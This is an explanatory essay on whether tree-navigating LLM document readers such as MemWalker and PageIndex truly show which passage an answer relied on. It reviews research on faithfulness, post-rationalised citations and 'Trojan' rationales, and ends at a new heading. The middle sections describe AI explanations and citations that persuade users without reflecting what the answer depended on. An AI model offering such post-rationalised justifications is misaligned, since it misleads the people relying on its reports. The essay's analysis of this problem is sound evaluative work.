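# Whether an LLM agent's path through a document tree shows which text its answer relied on

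## How an agent reads a long document through a tree, and what it shows

Tree navigation is a way for a language model to answer questions about long documents. The system first arranges the document as a hierarchy, with broad summaries at the top and the original text at the bottom. The model then moves down through the summaries until it opens a passage and answers. The system keeps a visible record of every move, and the makers of such systems say this makes the answers explainable, because a user can follow the model's path to the place where it found what it needed.

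A prompt is the text a model receives in one call. It usually contains a question, some instructions and whatever part of the document the system supplies. The context window is the maximum length of a prompt, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model can also state facts it learned in training without seeing the document, and researchers call this parametric knowledge. When a document is longer than the window, or costly to send in full, most systems use retrieval, in which a search program puts only the passages that look most relevant in the prompt. The common method converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, then selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

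In tree navigation, the language model makes that selection. *Walking Down the Memory Maze* (Chen, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) describes MemWalker, an early version built at Princeton University and Meta AI. Other researchers had already trained small neural networks to search a document by its titles and subsections. MemWalker instead uses a series of prompts to a general-purpose model, without additional training.

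### Building the tree and moving through it

MemWalker's program cuts the text into segments of 1,000 tokens, or 1,200 for government reports. It prompts the model to summarise each segment "comprehensively into a fluent passage". It then groups neighbouring summaries, with at most eight in a group (five for film and television scripts), and each group becomes a node one level up. If a group's combined text exceeds a set length, the model compresses each summary further. The program repeats the grouping until a single root remains.

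The segments at the bottom of the tree, called leaf passages, keep the author's wording, while the summary nodes above them are written by the model. The tree does not depend on any question, so a system can build it once and reuse it. However, an agent that sees a passage only through its summary cannot see details the summary omits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off that larger segments make the tree shallower but risk losing fidelity to the text.

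The program starts at the root and sends the model what the paper calls a triage prompt. This prompt contains the question, the numbered summaries of the nodes one level down, and an instruction to pick the summary "MOST LIKELY to contain information about the answer". The model first writes its stated reason, a sentence or two comparing the summaries, and then gives the number of its choice. The program opens that node and prompts the model again. A navigating agent is a language model that a program prompts repeatedly in this way, to choose each next node and finally to answer the question.

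At the bottom of the tree, the program switches to a leaf prompt, which shows the model a leaf passage under the label "Main text", followed by the question and, if the test is multiple choice, the answer options. If the answer can be inferred from the text above, the model must reply with action −2, its reasoning and the answer. Otherwise it must reply with action −1, and the program returns it to the parent node to try another branch. After three unreadable replies in a row, the program ends the run with "no answer".

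The leaf prompt has one more slot, above the main text, under the label "Story background information". The program fills it with carried text, meaning content from nodes that the agent visited earlier, trimmed to fit the window. The paper's name for this is working memory, and without it accuracy fell by 5% to 13%. In the paper's notation the model draws its response *r* from

LLM(*r* | *s*, *q*, *m*)

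where *s* is the text at the current node, *q* is the question and *m* is the carried text. The same formula covers the answer call, the single model call that writes the answer. The leaf passage is therefore one of two pieces of document text in that call, and the instruction about "the text above" applies to both of them.

### From the root to the answer: Ro on Mars

Chen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a science-fiction story from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The question is why a character named Ro changed his mind about the people on Mars being backward.

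At the root, the model sees two summaries. The first describes a story set on Mars that follows Ro's adventures, and the second describes Ro climbing down a cliff to rescue someone. The model picks the first, and its stated reason is that this summary mentions Ro's interactions with people from Earth and their advanced method of communication. The program opens that node, which is node 7 in the paper's diagram, and the model then moves to leaf 2.

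The model has reached the wrong leaf. The passage describes Ro carrying stones to use against the Oan, a tribe of rat-like creatures. The carried text above it explains that Ro has come home from his travels to find that the Oan have taken it over. Here the model also sees the four answer options for the first time, because the triage prompt contains only the question. It replies that the text does not mention Ro changing his mind, and gives action −1.

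The program returns to node 7 and the model chooses leaf number 3. In this passage a speaker says that the night before he thought "we on Mars are backward", but now he is not so sure. The model gives action −2 and option A, that Ro realised humans have made marriage too complicated despite their technology.

The model's reason for this answer begins "Ro initially sees Earth's customs as backward compared to Mars", but in the passage the speaker had thought Mars backward. The paper prints only the opening of the reason, and the rest may have corrected this. Still, in the example that Chen and colleagues chose to show how the system works, the passage fits the question better than the model's account of the passage does.

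A system of this kind can show its user four things.

| What the user sees | In the Ro example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed path | Root, node 7, leaf 2, back to node 7, leaf 3 | The program's log of the model's choices |
| Stated reasons | "Summary 0" mentions Ro's dealings with people from Earth, and so on at each step | Text that the model writes before each choice |
| Highlighted passage | The segment with the remark about Mars being backward | The leaf passage open when the model chose to answer |
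| Answer | Option A | The same call that writes the last stated reason |

Two of these rows are records. If the program works as designed, the agent opened those nodes in that order, and the highlighted passage was in the prompt when the model answered. The model writes the stated reasons itself, and no log confirms them.

The paper's abstract presents the whole display as an advantage. It says MemWalker "enhances explainability by highlighting the reasoning steps as it interactively reads", which refers to the path and the reasons, while "pinpointing the relevant text segments", which refers to the passage.

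### What the MemWalker experiments measured

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on 187 questions from QuALITY, 306 about film and television scripts, and 101 about government reports, and reported results for the longer documents in each set separately. On QuALITY stories of more than 8,000 tokens, MemWalker answered 73.6% of the questions correctly. A retrieval system that used the same language model and filled its context window with the segments nearest to the question answered 64.8% correctly. MemWalker scored 60.4% on long government reports and 64.5% on long scripts, while the retrieval system scored 52.1% and 62.2%.

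Chen and colleagues also tested the model with only the end of each story, as much as the context window would hold. This version scored 72.5% on the long QuALITY stories, 1.1 points below MemWalker, a difference of at most about two questions. On the full QuALITY set it scored 70.1%, compared with 67.4% for MemWalker. They suggest that the relevant segment often lies near the beginning or end of a text. The model answered these questions about as well without most of the story as it did by navigating through it, so a correct answer on this test is weak evidence about which passage produced it.

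The researchers also found that the text the agent processed over a whole path, including summaries, averaged 63% to 69% of the original document's length. For a story of 8,000 tokens, that would be more than 5,000 tokens, of which the highlighted passage makes up about 1,000.

Some of the remaining analyses vary the language model, the length of the document, the shape of the tree or the carried text. Others remove the stated reasons or count how often the agent turns back and still answers correctly. Nearly all of them measure accuracy. The claim of explainability rests on the system's design, because the paper does not test whether changing the highlighted passage changes the answer, or whether readers find that the display helps them judge an answer.

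These results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the design is less dated. The language model was Stable Beluga 2, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a window of 4,096 tokens, so a long QuALITY story was at least twice the length of anything the model could read at once.

### Headings in place of summaries

Since 2023, some agents have used a document's own headings as the tree. A contract or an annual report already has sections and subsections, and an agent that moves through them leaves a path that a reader can check against the table of contents. The hierarchy is hard to recover from a PDF, which records where the words sit on the page but often not which heading belongs under which.

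Ma, Lin and Parameswaran (2026), in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis*, recover a document's tree from the appearance of its headings. Their system, SHED, groups headings that share the same font, size, colour, capitalisation and numbering style, works out which groups rank above which, and builds a tree from the ranking. They aim for a "robust" tree, in which the text under every heading includes all the text that belongs there in the true tree, because they consider recovering the true tree unrealistic given how much layouts vary. Formally, *ts*′(*v*) ⊆ *ts*(*v*) for every heading *v*, where *ts*(*v*) is the text under *v* in the recovered tree and *ts*′(*v*) is the text under *v* in the true tree. Among robust trees, they prefer the most compact, the one with the least surplus text.

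The running example in the SHED paper is a question about Walmart's average operating income over three years, to be answered from the company's 170-page annual report. A keyword search finds operating income in two places, one of which covers only the United States segment. An agent needs the headings above each place to tell them apart, and can use them to go to "Consolidated Statements of Income" and read the right table. Across four sets of documents, agents with SHED's trees were 3% to 23% more accurate than agents with no tree or with a tree from another method, at as little as a tenth of the cost.

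Ma and colleagues found that language models asked to build such trees sometimes invent headings, and a path through an invented heading would look the same on the screen as a path through a real one. Their condition for a robust tree also allows a neighbouring subsection to be filed under the wrong heading. This does no harm to an agent that can ignore surplus text, but it would slightly mislead a user who relies on the heading to know what the agent opened.

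### Scoring many branches

MemWalker follows one branch at a time. *LLM-guided Hierarchical Search for End-to-end Reasoning Intensive Retrieval* (Gupta, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes LATTICE, a system that keeps many branches open. LATTICE searches a collection of documents rather than a single one. Each leaf of its tree is a document or a passage, and the nodes above hold short descriptions written by a model. At each step, the model scores all of a node's children between 0 and 1 and gives a reason for each score. The program keeps every unopened node in a queue and opens the two most promising each round, wherever they are in the tree. After 20 rounds, or 40 scoring calls, it returns a ranked list of documents.

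The raw scores turned out to be unreliable, because the same node can receive a different score when it appears beside different neighbours. Gupta and colleagues therefore add reference nodes from other branches to each call, and treat each raw score as a node's underlying score plus a shift that belongs to that particular call. They then combine the underlying scores along the path from the root:

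*p*(node) = α · *p*(parent) + (1 − α) · *ŝ*(node)

Here *ŝ* is the underlying score, *p* is the priority in the queue, the root has a priority of 1, and α is 0.5. A node with an underlying score of 0.4 below a parent with a priority of 0.8 gets a priority of 0.6. The reference nodes made a large difference on biology questions, where ranking quality rose from 46.9 out of 100 without reference documents at the leaves to 69.5 with ten.

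Gupta and colleagues describe one illustration of the search as a "glass box" view of a decision. It shows the model's reasons for scoring the children of one node and highlights the route to the documents known to be correct. This is a fair picture of part of the process, but a single route leaves out most of the 40 calls. The program also re-estimates all the underlying scores after every expansion, so a node's score can change after the agent has acted on it. LATTICE doesn't write an answer, and Gupta and colleagues evaluated its ranking of the documents but not how well the illustration explains the search.

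### PageIndex and its claim

VectifyAI makes the explainability claim for *PageIndex*, a system it offers both as open-source code and as a paid service. In the documentation for version 0.4.0, from October 2026, the company recommends PageIndex for long professional texts, including financial reports, legal documents and medical literature, and promises "traceable, explainable, and context-aware retrieval". It also compares PageIndex with embedding search, calling the results of embedding search "opaque" and those of PageIndex "traceable to explicit references".

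The indexing stage takes the tree from the document's layout, and a language model then summarises and refines it. In the second stage, a stronger model searches the tree. *RIT-RAG* (Pulivarthi, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives a document's whole tree at once, with titles and summaries but no body text, then repeatedly requests and reads promising nodes until it has enough to answer. The local version cites pages, while the paid service cites blocks within a page.

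When the company presented the system on the forum Hacker News in August 2025, the account page_index wrote in *Show HN* that this kind of retrieval "feels transparent, structured, and explainable" and could help teams trust its outputs. One reader disagreed, arguing that having a model navigate a structure prepared by a model was more approximate than calculating similarity, since nobody could be certain of the precise reasoning. Another accepted that point but added that embeddings are no better, because they depend on how someone trained the program that produces them. A third worried that an uninformative title could hide an important section. A lay reader can understand a stated reason more easily than a similarity score, but the reason is hard to verify, while the score can be recomputed exactly.

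VectifyAI's documentation includes benchmarks for the cost and time of building a tree, the cost of a question, and accuracy. One set has 62 questions on 34 PDF files, each with an answer stated plainly in the text, so that the company can attribute any wrong answer to a failure of retrieval or reading. That inference is sound, but it doesn't show what a right answer depended on. In another comparison, sending the model the entire file cost 2.1 times as much as using PageIndex for a 52-page document and 16.6 times as much for a 420-page one. The model could take in all 420 pages, so the tree is now a way to save money on documents of that size, whereas MemWalker needed one. None of these benchmarks tests whether an answer depends on the page the system cites for it.

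The documentation also reports 98.7% accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. The repository with those results, VectifyAI's *Mafin2.5-FinanceBench* (2025), attributes them to a system named Mafin 2.5. Pulivarthi and colleagues, who work mainly at IBM, obtained between 66.7% and 75.3% with their own implementation of PageIndex and three language models. The two results do not contradict each other, because the second task was harder. The system had to pick one filing out of 364 before it could open a tree, and it could not go back after a wrong pick.

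Unlike the makers' benchmarks, the IBM study compares what the agent read with the evidence that a benchmark lists for each answer. On WixQA, a set of customer-support questions, PageIndex with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read 52.5% of the listed evidence, and 46.2% of what it read was listed evidence. Its answers were still correct 93.0% of the time. The help pages may repeat information, so that an unlisted passage served equally well, or part of the evidence may have been enough. The model may also have known some of the answers already. A comparison with listed evidence can show that an agent looked in the right place, but not which text its answer relied on.

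### Several documents, several passages

RIT-RAG, proposed by Pulivarthi and colleagues, lets the agent search a whole collection without committing to one document. The agent writes a search query, and an ordinary retrieval program finds the 200 best-matching chunks of text. The program keeps the 50 best sections that contain these chunks, adds the headings above each section, and shows the agent the resulting pieces of tree, which may come from many documents. The agent then reads the sections it wants or writes a new query, within a limit of ten calls. The largest collection tested had 2.84 million web pages.

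One question asks for the growth rate of Lockheed Martin's revenue between 2020 and 2022. PageIndex opened a single filing and could not reach the 2022 figure. RIT-RAG found the income statement in two filings and computed the rate from both. Its agent read an average of 2.7 to 5.5 sections per question, depending on the benchmark. Everything the agent reads stays in the prompt until it answers.

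When the answer call contains several passages, the system needs a way to decide which to present as the source. MemWalker's program could identify the source from its log, because only one leaf passage was open when the model answered. In RIT-RAG, the model chooses. Its instructions require it to write its reasoning before every call, treat titles and summaries only as hints for navigation, avoid prior knowledge, and finish with a list of the sections "you used". The model writes this list just as it would write a stated reason, and the program can confirm from its log only that the agent opened the listed sections.

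## What it would mean for the display to be faithful

The word "explainable" covers four claims about a tree display, and each can be false independently of the others. Suppose an agent must find out how much notice a tenant has to give before leaving an office. It opens the lease's "Termination" section, then clause 14, which requires ninety days' notice for leases longer than five years. The agent answers "ninety days", and the display shows its path and stated reasons and highlights clause 14.

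| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The agent opened these nodes, in this order | A fault in the program left a node out of the log |
| The answer relied on the highlighted passage | The model would have said "ninety days" without clause 14, because leases in its training data often say so |
| The answer relied on nothing else of importance | The model took the length of the lease from a summary that the display does not highlight |
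| The stated reasons produced the choices | The model tends to pick the first heading in a list, and wrote a reason that happened to suit "Termination" |

An accurate log establishes only which nodes the agent opened. It doesn't guarantee that the text of every node on the path reached the answer call, because a program that trims the text it carries forward, as MemWalker's does, may have dropped an early node's text by then.

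### Faithfulness, plausibility and support

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones can produce very plausible explanations that may have nothing to do with the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

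People can't tell whether a display is faithful by inspecting it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An unfaithful display can also improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary display that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this display, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the right answers, but the highlights wouldn't show what the model had used. So asking readers whether a tree display's path looks reasonable, or counting the errors they catch with its help, doesn't test its faithfulness, though the count may be useful for other purposes.

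Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. But they think demanding perfect faithfulness is futile, since every explanation simplifies and some input will always show where it differs from the model's actual reasoning. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. For the lease-reading agent, a useful result might be that the highlighted clause mattered to the answer for nearly all questions about dates but only half of those about standard legal terms.

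A passage supports an answer if the answer follows from it, whether or not the model used the passage. Researchers often check for support with a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if the system also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

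Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another stating that Berlin has the best night-life, and the model answers "Berlin". If the model took the answer from the first document and cites that document, the citation is faithful. If it already had the answer from training and then searched for a document that agreed, it may cite the same document, and the citation is correct but post-rationalised. A model that only searches for the word "Berlin" may cite the night-life document, and that citation is both wrong and post-rationalised. A reader can catch this error by opening the document, but the faithful citation and the correct but post-rationalised one look identical. Wallat and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell those two apart without knowing how the model produced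 them. Their experiment, on a model built for retrieval, suggests that post-rationalised citations are common.

The two definitions differ on mistakes. If the agent misreads clause 14 and therefore answers "sixty days", Wallat and colleagues would call the citation unfaithful, because the clause doesn't support the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an explanation must be able to account for wrong outputs as well as right ones, so on their view a display that traces the error to clause 14 would be faithful. Their view is more practical for an audit because the auditor can check by reading whether the clause supports the answer, check by experiment whether the answer depended on the clause, and report the two results separately. From here on, "faithful" means only that an explanation correctly reports what the output depended on.

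### Reliance, and the difference between needed and enough

An answer relies on a piece of text if changing that text, and nothing else in the prompt, would change the answer. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so one prompt can produce several answers, and reliance comes in degrees. If the model outputs "ninety days" in 19 of 20 runs with clause 14 in the prompt and in 6 of 20 without it, that answer relies heavily on the clause, though not entirely.

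Saying that the model used a passage can mean that the passage was needed or that it was enough. A passage is needed if the answer changes when the passage is removed. It is enough if the model gives the same answer when that passage is the only text it has from the document. Clause 14 may be needed but not enough, because the model must also learn from somewhere that the lease runs for more than five years.

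In the Berlin example, the document naming the capital is enough for the model to answer "Berlin", but it is probably not needed. The document about night-life is also enough, but only because a model that knows the capital will say "Berlin" whatever it reads. Finding that a passage is enough therefore means little until the model has also been asked the question with no passage.

### The argument from construction

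The makers of a tree reader have a better argument for their display than the general appeal of a visible path.

1. The answer call can use only the text in its prompt.
2. The program puts only the selected text in that prompt.
3. The display shows the selected text.
4. The answer therefore cannot depend on anything else in the document.

This argument is older than tree navigation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a text classifier in two parts. A generator selects a few words from the input, which they call the rationale, and an encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. They tried it on beer reviews, where the system had to predict the stars that a reviewer gave for appearance, smell or palate. Nobody told the generator which words to select. The two parts learned together by minimising a cost:

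cost = ‖enc(*z*, *x*) − *y*‖² + λ₁‖*z*‖ + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

Here *x* is the review, *z* marks each word as selected (1) or not (0), *y* is the reviewer's rating, and enc(*z*, *x*) is the prediction from the selected words. The first term grows with the prediction error, the second with the number of selected words, and the third with the number of breaks between selected and unselected words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the system favours short, unbroken phrases. For appearance, 96% of the selected words fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 38% for a simple word-based classifier. This shows that the system selected words a person would expect, which is evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

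Jain, Pinter and colleagues state the argument most plainly in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). Their system, FRESH, trains its parts separately. One model learns the task from full texts and gives every word an importance score, an extractor keeps the words with the highest scores, and a new classifier learns and predicts from the extracts alone. The importance scores need not be faithful to anything, but Jain and colleagues hold that the extract is still a faithful explanation of the final prediction "because this was the only text available to the predictor". The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on some tasks. On film reviews, the best version scored 0.94 out of 1 using 30% of each text, compared with 0.95 for a model given the full text. On reports of medical trials, the scores were 0.68 with 10% of the text and 0.73 with all of it.

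In a tree reader, the navigating agent selects the text and the answer call makes the prediction. The argument then also needs to account for what the model learned in training and for carried text that the display doesn't highlight.

Even with those repairs, the conclusion is only that the answer can't depend on any part of the document outside the selected text. This is relevant to the claim that nothing else of importance mattered, but it doesn't establish that the answer depended on the selected text. For FRESH the gap is small, because a classifier that ignored its input would give every text the same label and score badly. But a large language model can ignore the document and still correctly name Berlin as the capital of Germany.

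### What the selection can hide

Critics of select-then-predict systems accept that the predictor receives only the selected text, but deny that this makes the text an explanation. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which a hidden classifier reads a whole review and decides whether it is positive or negative. The selector then passes on the first word of the review if the verdict is positive, and the first two words if it is negative, so the final classifier only has to count the words. This system would be as accurate as the hidden classifier, and its final classifier would receive only the selected words, but those words would not explain the verdict. The trick would be harder to spot if the selector passed on the three most positive or most negative words in the review, depending on the hidden verdict, because a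 person would find that rationale very reasonable.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call a selection a Trojan explanation when it carries the answer in an unexpected way like this. To see whether real systems could produce one, they trained a classifier to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For the design of Lei and colleagues, the classifier scored 69 out of 100 on film reviews, where guessing would score 50, and 41 on news topics, where guessing would score 25. For FRESH, it scored 54 and 35 on the same tasks. The positions therefore contain some information about the decision. FRESH leaked less than the older design on four of the five data sets that allow the comparison. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions,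 but nothing in the design prevents it.

They also describe a failure in which the selector uses no code. In an invented film review, a viewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and it bases its verdict on that word. But it was also trained to select words that people would consider good reasons, so it passes on "disappointed", and the predictor returns a negative verdict. If the film had been about Hawaii, the verdict would have been positive. The system predicts, selects and predicts again, although it appears only to select and then predict.

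This failure is the more worrying one for tree navigation. A prompted agent such as MemWalker has not been trained in a way that could lead its navigation steps and answer call to develop a code, but it does read summaries before passages. If a summary of "Termination" mentions ninety days' notice, the agent has an answer before it opens clause 14, and it may open that clause because it expects to find ninety days there. If another clause sets thirty days for ground-floor offices, the agent may never open it. A test of the answer call alone would correctly find that the answer relied on clause 14, but the decision that mattered came earlier. An auditor therefore has to check what the whole run relied on as well as what the answer call relied on.

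Training brings back the risk of a code. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) shows that when a selector and a predictor learn together, selection can create a link between a piece of text and a label that are unrelated in the original data. The bias comes from the selector's sampling, so cleaning the data doesn't remove it.

The other complaint is that nobody has explained the selector. Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale to the internal summary that an image classifier computes just before its last step. Researchers don't treat that summary as an explanation, because a black-box network produces it, and Zheng and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to a rationale, even though it is made of words. They tested whether the selection was stable in two such systems by replacing one word in a sentence with a near-synonym. Among edits that left the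 prediction unchanged, about a third altered the rationale in the more accurate system and just under a quarter did in the other. In the more accurate system, over 70% of these alterations affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and edited sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, which is close to guessing. The systems were small and labelled single sentences, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the test would suit a tree reader, whose path might also change when someone rewords a question.

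### What the defenders can keep

Jain and colleagues concede much of this in their conclusion. They claim to guarantee which part of the document the classifier used, but say their approach can't readily show why the system selected that part or how the classifier used it. As a technical defence, Liu and colleagues attack the trained system to expose false links between selected text and labels, then train the predictor not to learn them. They report better results than recent rival methods on six text data sets and two graph data sets.

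Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to change what the highlight is meant to show. Readers may take a highlight for a summary that the system made before deciding, or for evidence that it gathered afterwards, and select-then-predict systems guarantee neither. In their alternative, the model first answers from the full text. A selector then picks a passage, and the system checks that the model gives the same answer from that passage alone. The highlight is presented only as sufficient evidence for a decision already made, not as everything the model considered.

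The limited guarantee is still useful, particularly to a user who wants to dispute an answer. If the log is accurate and the agent never opened the clause about ground-floor offices, the tenant can argue that the answer ignored it. The path is better evidence of what the agent missed than of what it relied on. But the agent may have seen part of the clause in a summary, so the tenant can be sure only that it never read the original wording.

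### Two hard cases

Suppose the lease gives the monthly rent in clause 4 and again in a table on the first page, and both passages are in the prompt when the model answers. If an auditor removes either passage, the model still gets the rent from the other. A test that removes one passage at a time would therefore suggest that the answer relied on no text.

Such tests rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another. The assumption fails here because the effect of removing one passage depends on whether the other is present. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. If someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, they expect the model to change either its statement or how it reaches the statement, for example by turning to other evidence or its own memory. A citation can therefore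 be faithful even if the answer doesn't change. The answer relied on both passages together, so a display that highlights clause 4 alone is incomplete. In the Berlin example, the model's memory takes the place of the second passage, and memory is much harder to remove than a table.

In the other case, a passage only rules out a rival answer. A tenant asks when the lease allows an early exit. Clause 9 gives 1 June, a schedule at the back gives 1 March, and clause 31 says the schedule no longer applies. The model answers "1 June" and the display highlights clause 9. Without clause 31, the model might well have answered "1 March", so the answer relied on clause 31, even though that clause mentions no date and doesn't support the answer by itself. Wallat and colleagues' definition requires a faithful citation to support the answer, so a citation of clause 31 could not be faithful. If faithfulness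 is defined by dependence instead, a display that omits clause 31 leaves out something important.

People who ask why something happened usually want what Jacovi and Goldberg discuss as a contrastive explanation, a reason it happened rather than some particular alternative. "Elmo drank the water because he hates tea" explains why he chose water over tea, but not why he drank at all. Similarly, clause 31 explains why the answer is June rather than March, and clause 9 explains why it is June rather than any other date. A single highlight can't show which alternatives the highlighted text rules out. This also matters in multiple-choice tests such as the one used to evaluate MemWalker, because an agent can reach the right option by eliminating the others, and the passages that eliminated them may be far from the highlighted one.

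### Whether displayed sources raise trust when they shouldn't

The difference between support and reliance would matter less if people were cautious about displayed sources. Most of the evidence on whether they are comes from search engines and chatbots that cite web pages, and none of the studies below showed people a path through a document tree.

In the largest experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 people to represent the US adult population. Participants read AI-written search results on nine topics, with or without reference links, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the results were. The links raised trust on average, and did so as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was significant for three of the nine topics taken separately.

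Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people trusted an answer more when its citations were relevant. Their 303 participants put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citation, one or five, and for some participants the program took the links at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but random ones raised it by only about 0.13. Participants checked links, which meant only moving the mouse over one to see its address, for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without links.

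Votes from ordinary use suggest the same. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI answers to their own questions. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with a higher chance of winning the vote (coefficient 0.285), and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

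Experts seem less easily swayed by citations. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform on which researchers compare answers about scientific literature, reports that they clearly prefer relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of its comparisons, controlling for answer length and content. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a second, much smaller set of comparisons, experts also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. The experts in both sets knew the subject and had access to the cited sources.

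Sources can also improve people's judgement. In the experiments reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people less likely to accept incorrect answers and more likely to accept correct ones, although according to the paper, junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one better than the other. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 of 300 after reading truthful notes about each answer's sources and coverage. Some notes included an explicit statement that an answer had no traceable origin. A post-rationalised citation conceals this information, and a tree display that highlights a passage for every answer cannot provide it.

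A more detailed display may affect people's reported trust in a model more than their reliance on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for an answer claim by claim. The study's 26 participants reported less trust in the language model with this interface than with a plainer one, but there was no significant difference in how much they relied on its answers.

A reader of a tree display can open clause 14, see that it requires ninety days' notice, and catch an answer that the clause doesn't support. But to find out whether the answer relied on the clause, someone has to change the text and run the system again.

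## What else could have supplied the answer

Before changing anything, an auditor needs to list the other possible sources of the model's answer. In the lease example, these could include a summary of the "Termination" section, a clause the agent opened first and rejected, or the model's memory of other leases. If any of these would have produced "ninety days" without clause 14, the highlight on clause 14 is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

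### Building the list from saved prompts

The program should save the full prompt of every call, because the displayed path is not enough to identify what could have supplied the answer. The auditor starts with the call that produced the answer and sorts its prompt into text copied word for word from the document, summaries or notes written by a model, and text supplied by the user or the program.

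MemWalker's leaf prompt is short enough to check by hand. Chen and colleagues print parts of a run on a script from the television comedy *The Office*, in which the model is asked "Who invited Michael to his business school as a guest speaker?" and answers "Ryan".

| Source | What it contained | Could it have supplied "Ryan"? |
|---|---|---|
| Background slot (carried text) | A summary in which Michael and Ryan travel to a business school for a speech | Perhaps, since it names Ryan, but it doesn't mention an invitation |
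| Main text (leaf passage) | Dialogue in which Ryan tells Michael he will be a guest speaker in his class | Yes |
| Question | The wording above | No, though it implies that the person attends a business school |
| Answer options | None, because only the QuALITY questions have them | No |
| The model's memory | Whatever the model learned about a popular series | Possibly |

The paper abbreviates the final prompt, so the first row comes from an earlier leaf prompt in the same run. The agent chose the same branch again before it opened the last leaf, so the program presumably carried the same summary forward.

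That earlier call contained the question and the summary, but the part of its leaf passage that the paper prints doesn't mention an invitation. The agent turned back, so the summary and the model's memory were not enough to make it answer. This is a weak test of whether they could have supplied the answer, because the prompt allows an answer only if the text implies it, so a model that already suspected Ryan could still have turned back.

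The way Chen and colleagues made their questions also favours the summaries. For the scripts and government reports, they had a language model write each question from a human-written summary of the document. Each question therefore asks about something a person thought important enough to put in a summary, and a model-written summary is likely to mention it too.

In longer prompts, a program can search each part for the wording of the answer. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal, 2026) used this kind of search to check whether retrieved text contained the correct answer. The paper excluded yes-or-no questions and answers with fewer than three letters or digits, because these answers turn up in almost any text by accident. The search misses paraphrases, such as "three months" for "ninety days", and answers that the model has to calculate. Someone still has to read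 the parts where the search finds nothing.

A note that a model wrote may appear in the answer call's prompt when the page it was based on no longer does. The auditor therefore also has to find the call that produced the note and list what that call's prompt contained.

Text that appears only in the navigation calls can also influence the answer by affecting which leaf the agent reads. For example, MemWalker's triage prompt shows the agent several sibling summaries, and the ones it passes over don't normally appear in the leaf prompt.

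It is less clear whether a rejected leaf could have supplied the answer. Between 15% and 19% of MemWalker's paths included a step back. The carried text could in principle include a rejected leaf, but the printed examples show only summaries in the background slot. An auditor would have to check the saved prompts.

### What removing the carried text shows

The best evidence that this other text matters in MemWalker is that accuracy fell by 5% to 13% when Chen and colleagues left out the carried text. Some correct answers evidently depended on it. But they removed it from the whole run, so the model had less information both when choosing branches and when answering. Part of the loss may therefore come from runs that ended at the wrong leaf.

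A fall in accuracy also understates how many answers changed. If ten answers go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right, the number of correct answers falls by only six. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. An audit should therefore compare the answers question by question.

Across all calls in a run, the agent processed text equal to 59% to 64% of the document's length on paths that led to a correct answer, slightly less than the overall average of 63% to 69%. The answer call itself had to fit within 4,096 tokens, and a leaf passage takes up about 1,000, so up to three-quarters of that call could be something other than the highlighted passage.

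### Newer agents keep more in the prompt

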